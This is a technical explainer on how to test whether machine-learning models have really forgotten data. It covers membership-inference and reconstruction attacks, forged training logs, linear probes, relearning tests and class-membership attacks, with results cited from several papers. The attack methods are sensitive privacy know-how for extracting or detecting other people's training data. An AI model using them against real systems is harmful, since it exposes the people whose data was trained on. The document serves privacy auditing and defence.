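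Neyman and Pearson proved that no test can beat the likelihood ratio if the tester knows the two distributions of models exactly. U-LiRA only approximates this ratio, because it reduces each model to one score, estimates the score distributions from a limited number of shadow models and assumes that they are bell-shaped. Hayes and colleagues built a toy example in which the "forgotten" scores formed two separate humps. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, while a version with more flexible curves reached nearly 80%. A method that passes U-LiRA may therefore fail against a better attack.

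### Which unseen photos to compare, and which score to report

The unseen photos have to come from the same distribution as the forget set. Otherwise the attack may detect a difference between the photos that is unrelated to training. In the experiment with the 100 dogs, the retrained ResNet had an error of about 29% on the removed dogs and 17% on test images from all ten classes. Comparing those two groups with the crude attacker's formula from that experiment would give an attack accuracy of 56%, even though the retrained model had never seen the removed dogs. An unlearned model with an error of 17% on the removed dogs would get a perfect result from the same formula, even if it still retained information about some of them.

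Hayes and colleagues avoid this by comparing forgotten dogs only with unseen dogs. A similar comparison may not be enough for the seller's request. If she took all her photos in the same garage, an attacker could pick them out without using the model. The company should compare them with unseen bicycle photos from similar sellers and, if it has a retrained model, run the attack on that too. If the attack does clearly better than 50% on the retrained model, the comparison is probably faulty.

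Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Take two attacks, each tested on 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen photos:

| | Forgotten photos flagged | Unseen photos flagged | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 110 | 10 | 55% | 92% |
| Attack 2 | 550 | 450 | 55% | 55% |

Attack 2 gives a slight hint about everyone. Attack 1 reveals almost nothing about most people but identifies 110 photos with near certainty, and the people who sent those in have lost their privacy. The *true positive rate* is the share of forgotten photos that an attack flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unseen photos that it flags by mistake. Attack 1 has a true positive rate of 11% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for random guessing. Unlike accuracy, the true positive rate at this low false positive rate distinguishes the two attacks.

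The difference is larger in practice, where unseen photos usually far outnumber forgotten ones. With 1,000 forgotten and 100,000 unseen photos, Attack 1 would be correct for about 10% of the photos it flags as forgotten, and Attack 2 for about 1%.

### U-LiRA on 10,240 unlearned models

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. From each model they made 40 unlearned versions, each time removing a different random set of 200 dog images. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models as shadow models and half as targets. For each dog image, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. They tuned the settings of each unlearning method and discarded runs that failed by the method's own criteria.

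Before unlearning, both attacks were more than 78% accurate. The best unlearning methods were SCRUB and an L1-sparse method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many of the network's weights towards zero. Against these two, the basic attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to guessing. U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as much, so if the basic attack had scored 55%, U-LiRA would have scored between 60% and 65%. The basic attack did worse even though it could learn from labelled examples of what the target model itself had forgotten, which is an unrealistic advantage.

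The models were only 73% accurate on test images. They had trained on half the data and without data augmentation (the usual practice of randomly altering the training images), both of which encourage memorisation, so a well-trained commercial model might leak less. The comparison between the attacks is more likely to hold, because both were run on the same models. The two attacks also ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a developer could use the attack that needs less compute to choose a method, but not to estimate how private that method is.

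The averages hid large differences between photos. Every method made some of the forgotten dog photos easier to identify than before unlearning. Chance also had a large effect. Hayes and colleagues took one dog photo and made 100 models that had forgotten it, varying only the order of the training data. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability above 90% that the photo had been forgotten rather than never seen, but for ten of the models it wrongly classified the photo as never seen. A company that tests only one unlearned model could easily misjudge how exposed a particular photo is.

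Hayes and colleagues ran a similar experiment on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts with good responses and 300 texts they wrote for the test: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of invented personal information and 100 false or hostile answers. The model memorised all 300. They then made it unlearn one group at a time and attacked it after each of ten passes through the data. For the personal information and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%, while the basic attack was much less successful.

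The random strings show how over-forgetting develops. After two passes, the losses on forgotten strings largely overlapped with those on unseen strings, and attack accuracy dropped sharply. But the losses on forgotten strings kept rising until those strings could be distinguished from unseen ones again. By the tenth pass, the attack was as accurate as before unlearning.

Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by dropping each string from the unlearning procedure once it was as unlikely under the model as under models that had never seen it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Many of the dropped strings continued to become less likely, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. Choosing when to stop is also a problem for SCRUB's rewinding step, which uses one stopping point for the whole forget set. The average error can be right even when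 the errors on many individual photos are too high or too low.

### The most exposed photos

Random forget sets contain mostly photos that are already fairly safe. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the photos most at risk. They ran LiRA on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and selected 600 "vulnerable" images that LiRA identified easily and 600 "protected" ones that it could hardly identify. They put both groups into the forget set and attacked only the vulnerable images with their own per-example attack, RULI. The table compares the results with those for 600 randomly chosen images. TPR is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

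| Unlearning method | Accuracy, random images | TPR, random images | Accuracy, vulnerable images | TPR, vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse | 48% | 1% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3% | 68.3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 54.8% | 7% | 68.5% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 4% | 72.4% | 18.5% |

SCRUB seems almost perfectly private when tested on random images, but it clearly isn't when tested on vulnerable ones. The attack's accuracy is also a poor summary of privacy, because the attack is about equally accurate against SCRUB and gradient ascent but confidently identifies more than twice as many images after gradient ascent.

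These figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the averages over ten runs for SCRUB were similar (65.5% accuracy and a true positive rate of 11.8%). Much of the increase came from the choice of images. Against SCRUB, U-LiRA had a true positive rate of 1.1% with its original choice of random images from one class and 8.6% with vulnerable images. Switching to RULI but keeping the random images raised the rate only to 1.7%. Naderloui and colleagues used their own reimplementation of U-LiRA, so the comparison between U-LiRA and RULI is less certain than the effect of the images, which appears with both attacks.

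RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA treats as one: whether an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, and whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on a photo. In U-LiRA's written procedure, the "unseen" scores come from retrained models. An outsider, however, has only the unlearned model, and unlearning can change a model's confidence even on photos it never trained on. Suppose retrained models are 95% confident about a certain dog photo, but unlearned models are 80% confident, whether they unlearned that photo or never trained on it and unlearned others. The outsider can't tell whether the model ever trained on the photo, although the model clearly differs from a retrained one.

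RULI therefore measures privacy by comparing models that forgot the photo with models that never saw it but did unlearn other photos, and it measures closeness to retraining in a separate test. The L1-sparse method did well on privacy, where the attack was only 54.4% accurate. It did badly on closeness to retraining, because a tester could tell unlearned models from retrained ones 81.1% of the time. A company that only needs to protect the seller from outsiders might accept this result, but the method would not satisfy the epsilon-delta definition, which requires the whole model to resemble a retrained one.

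This distinction affects how to read the results of Hayes and colleagues. In their image experiment, the models that had never seen a given dog had unlearned other dogs, so the comparison was the one an outsider would face. In the PaLM 2 experiment, the "unseen" scores came from models that hadn't unlearned anything, so the 80% measures how far the unlearned models were from retrained ones. An outsider with only an unlearned model might do worse.

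All these attacks take a lot of compute. For 1,200 target images, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much compute as training one shadow model, and RULI about 36 times as much. A company could use less compute by testing the unlearning method on a smaller model than the one it uses.

### A test that needs no extra models

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs much less computation and evaluates a whole group of photos together instead of one at a time. Photos used in training all help shape the same parameters, so the model's internal responses to them should become slightly dependent on one another. Its responses to photos it wasn't trained on should be less dependent.

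The tester splits the forgotten photos at random into two halves and measures the dependence between the model's responses to each half, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is close to zero for independent data and higher for dependent data. Reshuffling one half 200 times gives 200 values. The tester repeats this for a group of photos that the model is known to have trained on and a group that it is known not to have, then checks which of the two the forgotten group resembles more.

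Zhang and colleagues first tried this on retrained models, where they knew the right answer. They scored the test by F1, which combines how many of the groups it finds with how often its picks are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On a ResNet-18 with 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the score was 0.88 for groups of 400 images and 0.97 for groups of 2,000. On the smaller All-CNN, the scores were only 0.61 and 0.82.

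They then tested unlearned models with 100 groups of 1,000 removed images. An ordinary membership attack based on confidence gave almost the same result for the retrained model and three of the four unlearning methods. The new test classed 87% of the groups as unseen for the retrained model and 84% for a method that trains on random labels, but only 3% for a method called Unroll, whose failure the ordinary attack had missed.

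The test may also have passed a method that should fail. The random-label model was still 98.6% accurate on the removed images, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model, which suggests that the random-label model still held information about many of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test might react to general damage to the model as well as to unlearning.

The test is also unsuitable for most individual requests. The seller has 200 photos, half as many as the smallest group tested, and a person who wants one photo removed has no group to test. Even with enough photos, a group result could miss a few that the model still retains information about. The test seems most useful as a quick check after a large deletion, before the company runs a per-example attack on the photos most at risk.

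### People who did not ask for deletion

Unlearning can also expose people whose data stays in the model. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, SCRUB and the L1-sparse method each made more than half of the retained examples easier to identify as training data, and NegGrad+ did so for nearly 70%. This is probably because these methods train the model further on the retained data, which can increase memorisation.

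Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar effect even when the unlearning method was full retraining. An existing attack correctly labelled about 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training data before unlearning and more than 90% afterwards. They don't report how many unseen images the attack wrongly labelled as training data in this comparison. If the attack had become more likely to label any image as training data, the 90% figure would overstate the harm.

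Their own attack uses the outputs of both the original and the unlearned model to sort images into forgotten, retained and unseen. With three equally large groups, guessing would be right a third of the time. After full retraining, the attack's overall score was 92.5% on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos in 200 classes, and 59.3% on CINIC-10, a larger collection similar to CIFAR-10.

Full retraining is supposed to be the ideal result, but it does badly here because someone who saved the original model's answers can look for what changed, and a perfect deletion changes exactly what depended on the deleted data. The membership game doesn't test for this because it gives the adversary only the unlearned model. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of five employees, £40,000, then deletes one person's record and publishes the new average of £38,000. Anyone who saw both averages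 can calculate that the deleted salary was 5 × 40,000 − 4 × 38,000 = £48,000.

Deleting data from simple machine-learning models can also expose it. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, can completely reveal a deleted example to someone who can query the classifier before and after the deletion. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions of data deleted from linear regression models.

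Attackers can use deletion requests to expose other people's data. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that for certain tasks, an attacker who contributes a small number of records can request their deletion and use the resulting changes to reconstruct almost the entire remaining dataset. The attack works even if the system retrains perfectly after each deletion, and on tasks that would be safe if nobody could delete anything. They propose a different definition of unlearning that limits what deletions reveal about everyone else's data.

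A company that lets outsiders query its model both before and after unlearning should therefore test for this separately. Fu and colleagues tried three defences: showing only the predicted label, using dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and training with differential privacy. All three weakened their attack, and dropout gave the best trade-off between protection and accuracy.

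### Can a finished model prove that its owner deleted the data?

So far the tester has been an honest company that wants to know whether its method works, but the seller may not trust the company. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of the final model could reassure her, because training with or without her photos can produce the same parameters.

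Their argument depends on how neural networks usually train. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Very different batches can produce nearly the same average. If a batch included one of the seller's photos, the company may be able to find another batch without that photo that would have changed the parameters almost identically. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

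Forging also defeats an audit of the training log. The log records the parameters and the batch at each step, so an auditor can repeat any step and check that it leads to the next set of parameters. The auditor has to allow a small tolerance because different computers round numbers differently. A dishonest company could replace every batch that contained the seller's photos with a forged one, leave the model untouched, and present the log as proof of retraining.

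Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network trained on handwritten digits. To replace a batch, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining discrepancy was about one in a million. They also prove that for any tolerance above zero, there are datasets for which the log contains no information about which data the company used. They conclude that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm, and that an outsider must be able to check this.

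Forging may be harder in practice than this suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing attacks don't match the original updates closely enough, so an auditor can easily detect them. In theory, many different batches might produce exactly the same update, but a forger needs one made up of permissible data, such as real images. This helps an auditor who can set a strict tolerance, but it doesn't rule out better forgeries, and the paper calls for more research into them.

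Another reply is to accept the conclusion and try to make the procedure checkable. Thudi and colleagues themselves suggest verifiable computation, in which a company proves mathematically that it ran a given program on given data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning using zero-knowledge proofs, which let an auditor confirm the computation without seeing the private data. It also protects against two known ways of forging.

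The objection limits what membership attacks can establish. An attack that reliably identifies forgotten photos refutes a claim of successful unlearning, but a failed attack proves nothing by itself. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues has examples of both. One method they tested has a privacy proof that assumes a convex loss. When they used it on a neural network that violates this assumption, they got a lower bound on ε of 142.5, which is strong evidence that the guarantee didn't carry over. For a certified method called model clipping, the bound stayed near zero even with settings that permitted an ε of 100,000. A guarantee that loose offers practically no protection, so the near-zero result may only mean that the audit was too weak to find a leak.

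### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their data erased only in certain cases, such as when they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The company must then erase it "without undue delay" unless an exception applies, such as a legal obligation to keep records. The article doesn't mention machine-learning models or specify a test for whether a model has forgotten someone.

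In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks a model should resist, but it doesn't prescribe a particular attack, an acceptable success rate or a comparison with a retrained model. It also concerns whether a whole model is anonymous, not whether the company has removed one seller's photos.

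## Class removal: the class should no longer be predicted

When the marketplace stops listing child car seats, it wants the classifier to stop predicting "child car seat" and to classify everything else as accurately as before. It doesn't need to protect anyone's privacy in this case.

By this standard, class removal succeeds if the model almost never predicts the removed class, whatever photo it receives, and stays accurate on the remaining classes. The company needs three groups of photos to check the first part. The 5,000 car seat photos from the training set show whether the model still gives them their old label. The second group is new car seat photos, because an unlearning method could teach the model wrong answers for only those 5,000 photos and leave it able to recognise other car seats. The third group contains everything else, such as pushchairs, office chairs and blank walls,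 because the model may still label a pushchair as a car seat even after it stops giving car seats that label.

For the second part, the company should count only photos from the nine remaining categories. Suppose it has 100 test photos per category, and the original model labels 920 of the 1,000 correctly, including 95 car seats. If the unlearned model still labels the other 825 correctly but none of the car seats, its accuracy over all 1,000 photos drops from 92% to 82.5%, although nothing has gone wrong. On the 900 photos from the remaining categories, accuracy is 91.7% both before and after unlearning.

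This test of the model's outputs is enough for a retired product category. Customers won't notice if part of the network still responds to car seats, and the company may even benefit from this if the category comes back. The test also agrees with retraining on predicted labels, as it did in the experiment that removed every dog image. It doesn't show what should happen when someone uploads a car seat anyway. The classifier will put the image in one of the other nine categories unless the company adds a "none of these" option.

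### Removing a class by changing one number

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, show how little it takes to pass this test. Most of an image classifier's layers turn a photo x into a list of numbers, its *features*, written φ(x). The last layer then gives each class k a score:

z_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights, one per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The *offset* b_k is a constant that the layer adds for every photo. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

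Their method, BiasShift, subtracts a constant β from the offset of the removed class and changes nothing else. (The "bias" in the name is the bias term, the usual word for the offset, not a bias learned from data.) Suppose a car seat photo scores 9 for "car seat", 4 for "pushchair" and 1 for "bicycle", and ignore the other categories. The probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. With β = 15, the car seat score becomes −6, and the probabilities become 0.004%, 95.3% and 4.7%. "Pushchair" is still about 20 times as likely as "bicycle".

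Zheng and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, also with β = 15. Accuracy on test images of the removed class fell from 93.20% to 0, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%. The rise came from about 55 of 9,000 images that the model had previously mistaken for the removed class. A model retrained without the class scored 0 on that class and 95.67% on the others, so BiasShift did slightly better than retraining on these measures, and it was about 110,000 times faster. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, accuracy on the removed class also fell to zero, without lowering accuracy on the other classes.

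But the features are unchanged, and adding 15 back to the offset restores the original model. This is *output suppression*, in which the model stops giving an answer but the information behind it remains. Accuracy on the removed class, accuracy on the remaining classes and running time can't distinguish output suppression from a deeper change.

BiasShift may still be the best way for the marketplace to retire a category, since it takes almost no effort and the company can easily reverse it. Zheng and colleagues offer it only as a diagnostic and warn that it doesn't protect privacy.

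### How the offset reveals the removed class

Anyone who can read the model's parameters can also see which class BiasShift removed, because one offset is far below all the others. Zheng and colleagues measure this with a stability score:

stability = 100% / (1 + gap)

The gap is the difference between the average offset of the removed classes and that of the remaining classes, ignoring its sign. These are the scores for one removed class on CIFAR-10, with the gaps that they imply:

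| Model | Stability score | Gap between offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.09% | 0.03 |
| Retrained | 86.29% | 0.16 |
| Random labels | 95.41% | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 61.08% | 0.64 |
| BiasShift | 6.26% | 14.97 |

The retrained model has a gap too, for a reason that follows from ordinary training. After each image, training changes the offset of class k by

η(1 − p_k) if k is the image's label, and −η·p_k if it isn't

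where η is the learning rate (the step size) and p_k is the probability that the model gave to class k. Only images of a class can raise its offset. If the retain set has no car seats, every photo lowers the car seat offset a little. The push weakens as p_k approaches zero, which probably explains why the gap stays small. Zheng and colleagues caution that the formula describes the simplest form of training, and that practical refinements change the exact path.

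So the offset can reveal a missing class even after perfect retraining. Judging by another of their scores, the retrained CIFAR-10 model's offset for the missing class was about 0.14 below the lowest of the other nine. This difference nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have many more classes. A low offset is therefore evidence of unlearning only if it is lower than retraining would make it, as it was for SCRUB and, far more obviously, for BiasShift.

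Zheng and colleagues propose two methods that keep the offset from falling. With one class removed from CIFAR-10, both brought the stability score to about 97%, which is closer to the original model's score than to the retrained model's. The methods hide the outlier but freeze the features, so any information the features contained about the class is still there.

Random-label training, which trains the model on a randomly chosen wrong label for each forgotten image, shows the same limitation. The resulting model's offset looks ordinary, so checking only the offsets would reveal nothing wrong. A tester has to examine the model's features to find out what it still contains.

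### Linear probes

In a *linear probe*, the tester replaces the last layer of the unlearned model, freezes the earlier layers, and trains the new layer on the whole training set, including the removed class with its original labels. If the new layer can recognise images of the removed class that it was not trained on, the features from the earlier layers still separate that class from the others.

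*An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports this test for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over experiments that each removed a different one of the ten classes. The table gives accuracy on test images of the removed class:

| Model | Its own last layer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.35% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.49% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.09% |

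After random-label training, the model labelled none of the images correctly, but with a new last layer, its accuracy was within two points of the original model's.

The paper explains this by how features and weights line up. When a classifier has trained until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the features of each class k gather tightly around their average, μ_k, and the weights w_k point in the same direction as μ_k. Suppose unlearning then uses gradient ascent on class k and the features stay where they are. The paper proves that, in an idealised version of this situation, the weights become

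w_k = −(1 − γ)·μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

An image of the class still has features close to μ_k, but the weights now point away from those features. Its score is therefore roughly −(1 − γ) times the squared length of μ_k, which is negative.

Experiments that changed only the last layer support this account. On CIFAR-10, random-label training of the last layer alone gave 0% accuracy on the removed class and 93.39% on the rest. Training the whole network gave 0% and 92.93%. Judged by outputs alone, updating every parameter may therefore achieve no more than leaving the features unchanged and updating only the last layer.

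A probe on the retrained model can recognise most images of the removed class (77.35%), even though the model never trained on that class. Features that help a network recognise trucks and ships also describe automobiles, and the probe learns to combine them from the tester's labelled automobile images. A successful probe is therefore evidence of residue only if it does better than the same probe on a retrained model. By that comparison, random-label training left about 15 points of residue. SCRUB's 74.79% is below the retrained model's score, so this test detected no residue, although the score alone would have suggested that unlearning had clearly failed.

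Sometimes the probe scores higher on the retrained model than on the original, which leaves no room to detect residue. In the experiments that removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe was 85.20% accurate on the retrained model and 75.00% on the original. These are averages over five classes with 100 test images each, so they are less precise than the CIFAR-10 figures, but they give no reason to think that a high probe score means residue. In the experiments that removed ten classes, in groups of related ones, the probe was 60.94% accurate on the retrained model, 75.90% on the original and 72.08% after random-label training. The retrained model probably had fewer useful features because the closest relatives of each removed class were also removed. If so, probes are most informative about classes that resemble nothing in the retain set.

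The retrained model also has to come from the same experiment. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) also ran linear probes on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but their retrained model scored only 45.14%. They removed only the airplanes and started from a network already trained on CIFAR-100. A probe accuracy of 65% would be well above retraining in their experiment and well below it in the earlier one. Their SCRUB result, 46.02%, agrees with the earlier ones. SSD, a method that shrinks the parameters most important to the forgotten images, scored 70.24%, about 25 points above retraining.

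### Why the features survive

One explanation is that unlearning methods mostly change the end of the network. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied SalUn, which applies random-label training only to the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, because these weights are thought to matter most for the class. They compared this selection with a random selection of the same size and with no selection, keeping everything else the same. The class was equally recoverable in all three cases.

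On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the forget set's squared gradient was already in the last layers before any selection, so all three versions mostly changed the same part of the network. A recovery test using five examples of the removed class scored about 52 percentage points higher on these models than on a retrained one. On CIFAR-100, the results were close to the retrained model's, which again suggests the test has little to detect there.

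Updating earlier layers may not solve this problem. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the last layer so that only the earlier layers could change, a linear classifier could still separate the removed class.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* also tests a method that ties each class's weights to its average features, so that the weights can't simply turn away from those features. Combined with UNSIR, which damages the model with artificial noise and then repairs it, this method lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.16%. The retrained model's was 77.35%, so the method removed more than training on the class had added. But the unlearned model still labelled 12.91% of the removed class correctly. With random-label training, it labelled 80.70% correctly, and the probe's accuracy was 85.71%, above the retrained model's. For the marketplace, both results are worse than BiasShift's,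 because the classifier would keep predicting "car seat".

### Relearning tests

A *relearning test* trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how easily it relearns the class. Yong and colleagues gave each model five images of the removed airplanes and counted how many passes through the data it needed to recognise at least 90% of new airplanes. They did the same with ten retrained models.

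| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not reached |

Models unlearned with SSD or POUR-D (a method that tries to change the features as well as the outputs) relearned airplanes in fewer passes than any retrained model, and lost less accuracy on the other classes while doing so. This is good evidence that some information about airplanes remained after unlearning, though it comes from only three runs per method.

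SCRUB was the fastest of all, but a model that recognises 90% of airplanes and nothing else has probably begun to classify everything as an airplane. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) excludes such cases by defining relearning as a rise of at least a set amount in accuracy on the removed class, while accuracy on the other classes falls by no more than another set amount.

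Relearning tests and probes can give different results, as they did for Amnesiac, a relabelling method. A probe on the Amnesiac model identified 74.68% of the forgotten images, compared with 45.14% for the retrained model, yet the Amnesiac model never relearned the class from five images. A probe trains only one new layer and uses thousands of labelled examples, whereas this relearning test uses five. An outsider with many airplane photos would be better able to recover the class than the relearning result suggests.

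Yong and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of the features, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. For forgotten images, pairs of retrained models had an average similarity of about 0.80, while SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52, a difference the probe didn't detect. This is a problem if the whole model should resemble a retrained one, but it doesn't show that SCRUB kept information about airplanes, because unrelated damage could also change the features.

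### Relearning without any images

When a tester supplies real images of the removed class, some of the recovery comes from those images. Dehghani and colleagues avoid this with an audit that uses no real images to bring the class back. The tester needs the model's parameters and the name of the removed class, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate random lists of numbers with the same length as the model's features, and feed them straight into the last layer.
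2. For each remaining class, collect many of the lists that the layer assigns to it.
3. Keep the most confident assignments with their labels. Relabel the least confident ones as the removed class.
4. Train the last layer on this artificial data, with the other layers frozen.
5. Measure accuracy on real images, which play no part in the training.

The points classified with the least confidence tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the removed class may once have had its own region. They don't need to look like features of real car seats. Dehghani and colleagues prove that a training step on these points raises the removed class's expected score relative to another class if their average is sufficiently aligned with the average features of the real images.

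Even a successful recovery could simply mean that the model has good general features. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a model retrained without the same class. They found substantial recovery after several unlearning methods, but it exceeded the retrained model's score for only some of them. The other methods did no worse than retraining, even though the test recovered the removed class without any photos.

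### Where images of a missing class go

The label that a model gives to images of the removed class can also reveal that it once trained on them. A classifier with no "none of these" option must assign every image to one of its classes, and the labels that retrained models give aren't random. The network that Khalil and colleagues retrained without trucks labelled most trucks as automobiles. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) also reports the reverse, that a network retrained without automobiles labels most automobiles as trucks.

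A model retrained without automobiles can mistake them for trucks partly because the two look alike, with wheels, windows and a road underneath, and partly because it never had to learn to tell them apart. When the original model trains on an automobile, each step lowers the score of every wrong class in proportion to the probability the model gives that class. "Truck" is the most likely mistake, so training lowers its score most. The retrained model never gets this correction, so the features of automobiles can end up among those of trucks.

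The original model's second choice is therefore a poor guide to what a retrained model would predict. Suppose the original model gives an automobile photo 90% for "automobile", 5% for "truck", 3% for "ship" and 2% for "frog". Removing "automobile" and scaling the rest to total 100% gives 50%, 30% and 20%. BiasShift produces almost exactly these probabilities, because it leaves the ratios between the remaining classes unchanged. The retrained model would usually give "truck" a much higher probability.

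### The class membership attack

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turn this pattern into a test of whether a model once trained on a class. The attacker trains a few models without automobiles (three in the main experiments) and uses them to find the nearest remaining class:

1. For each remaining class, such as "truck", record the score that a retrained model gives to that class on test images of trucks and of the other remaining classes.
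2. Train a simple classifier to separate trucks from the others by this score alone.
3. Apply it to test images of automobiles and note how many pass as trucks.
4. Repeat for every remaining class, average over the retrained models, and choose the class with the highest share.

The attacker then trains the same kind of truck classifier on the scores of the suspect model and checks how many automobiles pass. If the share is far from that of the retrained models, the suspect model has probably unlearned the class instead of never having trained on it. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the shares were:

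| Model | Automobiles that pass as trucks |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.10% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.65% |
| Random labels | 35.18% |
| SCRUB | 9.74% |
| SalUn | 6.51% |

The last three models can be told apart from a retrained model by their mistakes. Random-label training, which SalUn also uses, teaches the model that "truck" is no better an answer for an automobile than the other eight remaining classes. The results for handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 were similar. In CIFAR-100, about 75% of beavers were classified as shrews after retraining, compared with 6.53% after SalUn.

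SCRUB's result is compatible with its earlier one, where a basic membership attack was barely better than guessing after SCRUB removed a whole class. That attack compared forgotten images with unseen images of the same class, in a single model. If the model's outputs are equally unusual for all automobile images, the basic attack can't tell the two groups apart. The class membership attack can detect the unusual outputs because it compares the model with retrained ones.

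An attacker doesn't need the company's training data. In another experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in half, trained the target model on one half, and gave the attacker the other half to train a single retrained model. The attacker saw only the target's output probabilities. The share of automobiles that passed as trucks was 83.1% for the retrained model, 9.4% for SCRUB and 2.11% for SalUn.

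The attacker must suspect a particular class and have images of it. The normal share varies between classes. Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it was 95.27% for retrained models, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points, so a share of 80% could be normal for one class and suspicious for another. The differences for SCRUB and SalUn are far too large for this variation to matter, but the result for fine-tuning is harder to judge without retrained models for the same class.

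Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also propose a defence, TREW (tilted reweighting). It multiplies each scaled-up probability by e^(β·s), where s measures how similar that class is to the removed one and β (unrelated to the β in BiasShift) sets the strength of the adjustment. It then scales the results to add up to 100% and trains the model to output these probabilities for the forgotten images. In the automobile example, if β·s is 2 for "truck", 0.5 for "ship" and 0 for "frog", the targets change from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 84%, 11% and 5%.

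With β at zero, which means training towards the plain scaled-up probabilities, only 47.2% of automobiles passed as trucks. With β at 10, the share was 82.1%, close to the result of retraining. With β at 20, it was 98.6%, but accuracy on the remaining classes fell from about 94% to 77.67%. The result at zero suggests that BiasShift would also fail the attack, although the experiments didn't include BiasShift.

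A model can pass the class membership attack and still be detectable as unlearned by another test. The same researchers used U-LiRA to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones, with three shadow models of each kind. It was 71.12% accurate against TREW and 71.91% against SCRUB. TREW reproduces the most conspicuous behavior of a retrained model, but U-LiRA evidently detects other differences.

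### Tests for open and secret removals

If the removal is no secret, as with the car seats, the company can stop after the output tests and doesn't need probes, offsets or class membership attacks. It should check the three groups of photos and measure accuracy separately for each remaining category, because an average over nine categories can hide serious damage to one. It should check pushchairs especially carefully, since they are probably the closest to the removed class.

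If the company gives the model's parameters to others and doesn't want them to bring the class back easily, it should also run a linear probe and a relearning test, and compare the results with those of several retrained models. BiasShift fails here because restoring one number restores the class. Even full retraining won't stop someone with enough labelled photos from teaching the model the class again. If the model must stay unable to recognise the class even then, removing the class's training data isn't enough, and matching a retrained model is no longer the right target.

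Secrecy matters when the removal reveals something. A face recognition system may have one class per person, and knowing that it once recognised someone could show that they were a customer or an employee. The company still needs to run the output tests, but it should add a class membership attack and use U-LiRA to compare the model with retrained models. If outsiders can read the parameters, the company should also check the offsets. It should run probes and relearning tests in that case too, because an outsider could use unusually well-preserved features as evidence.

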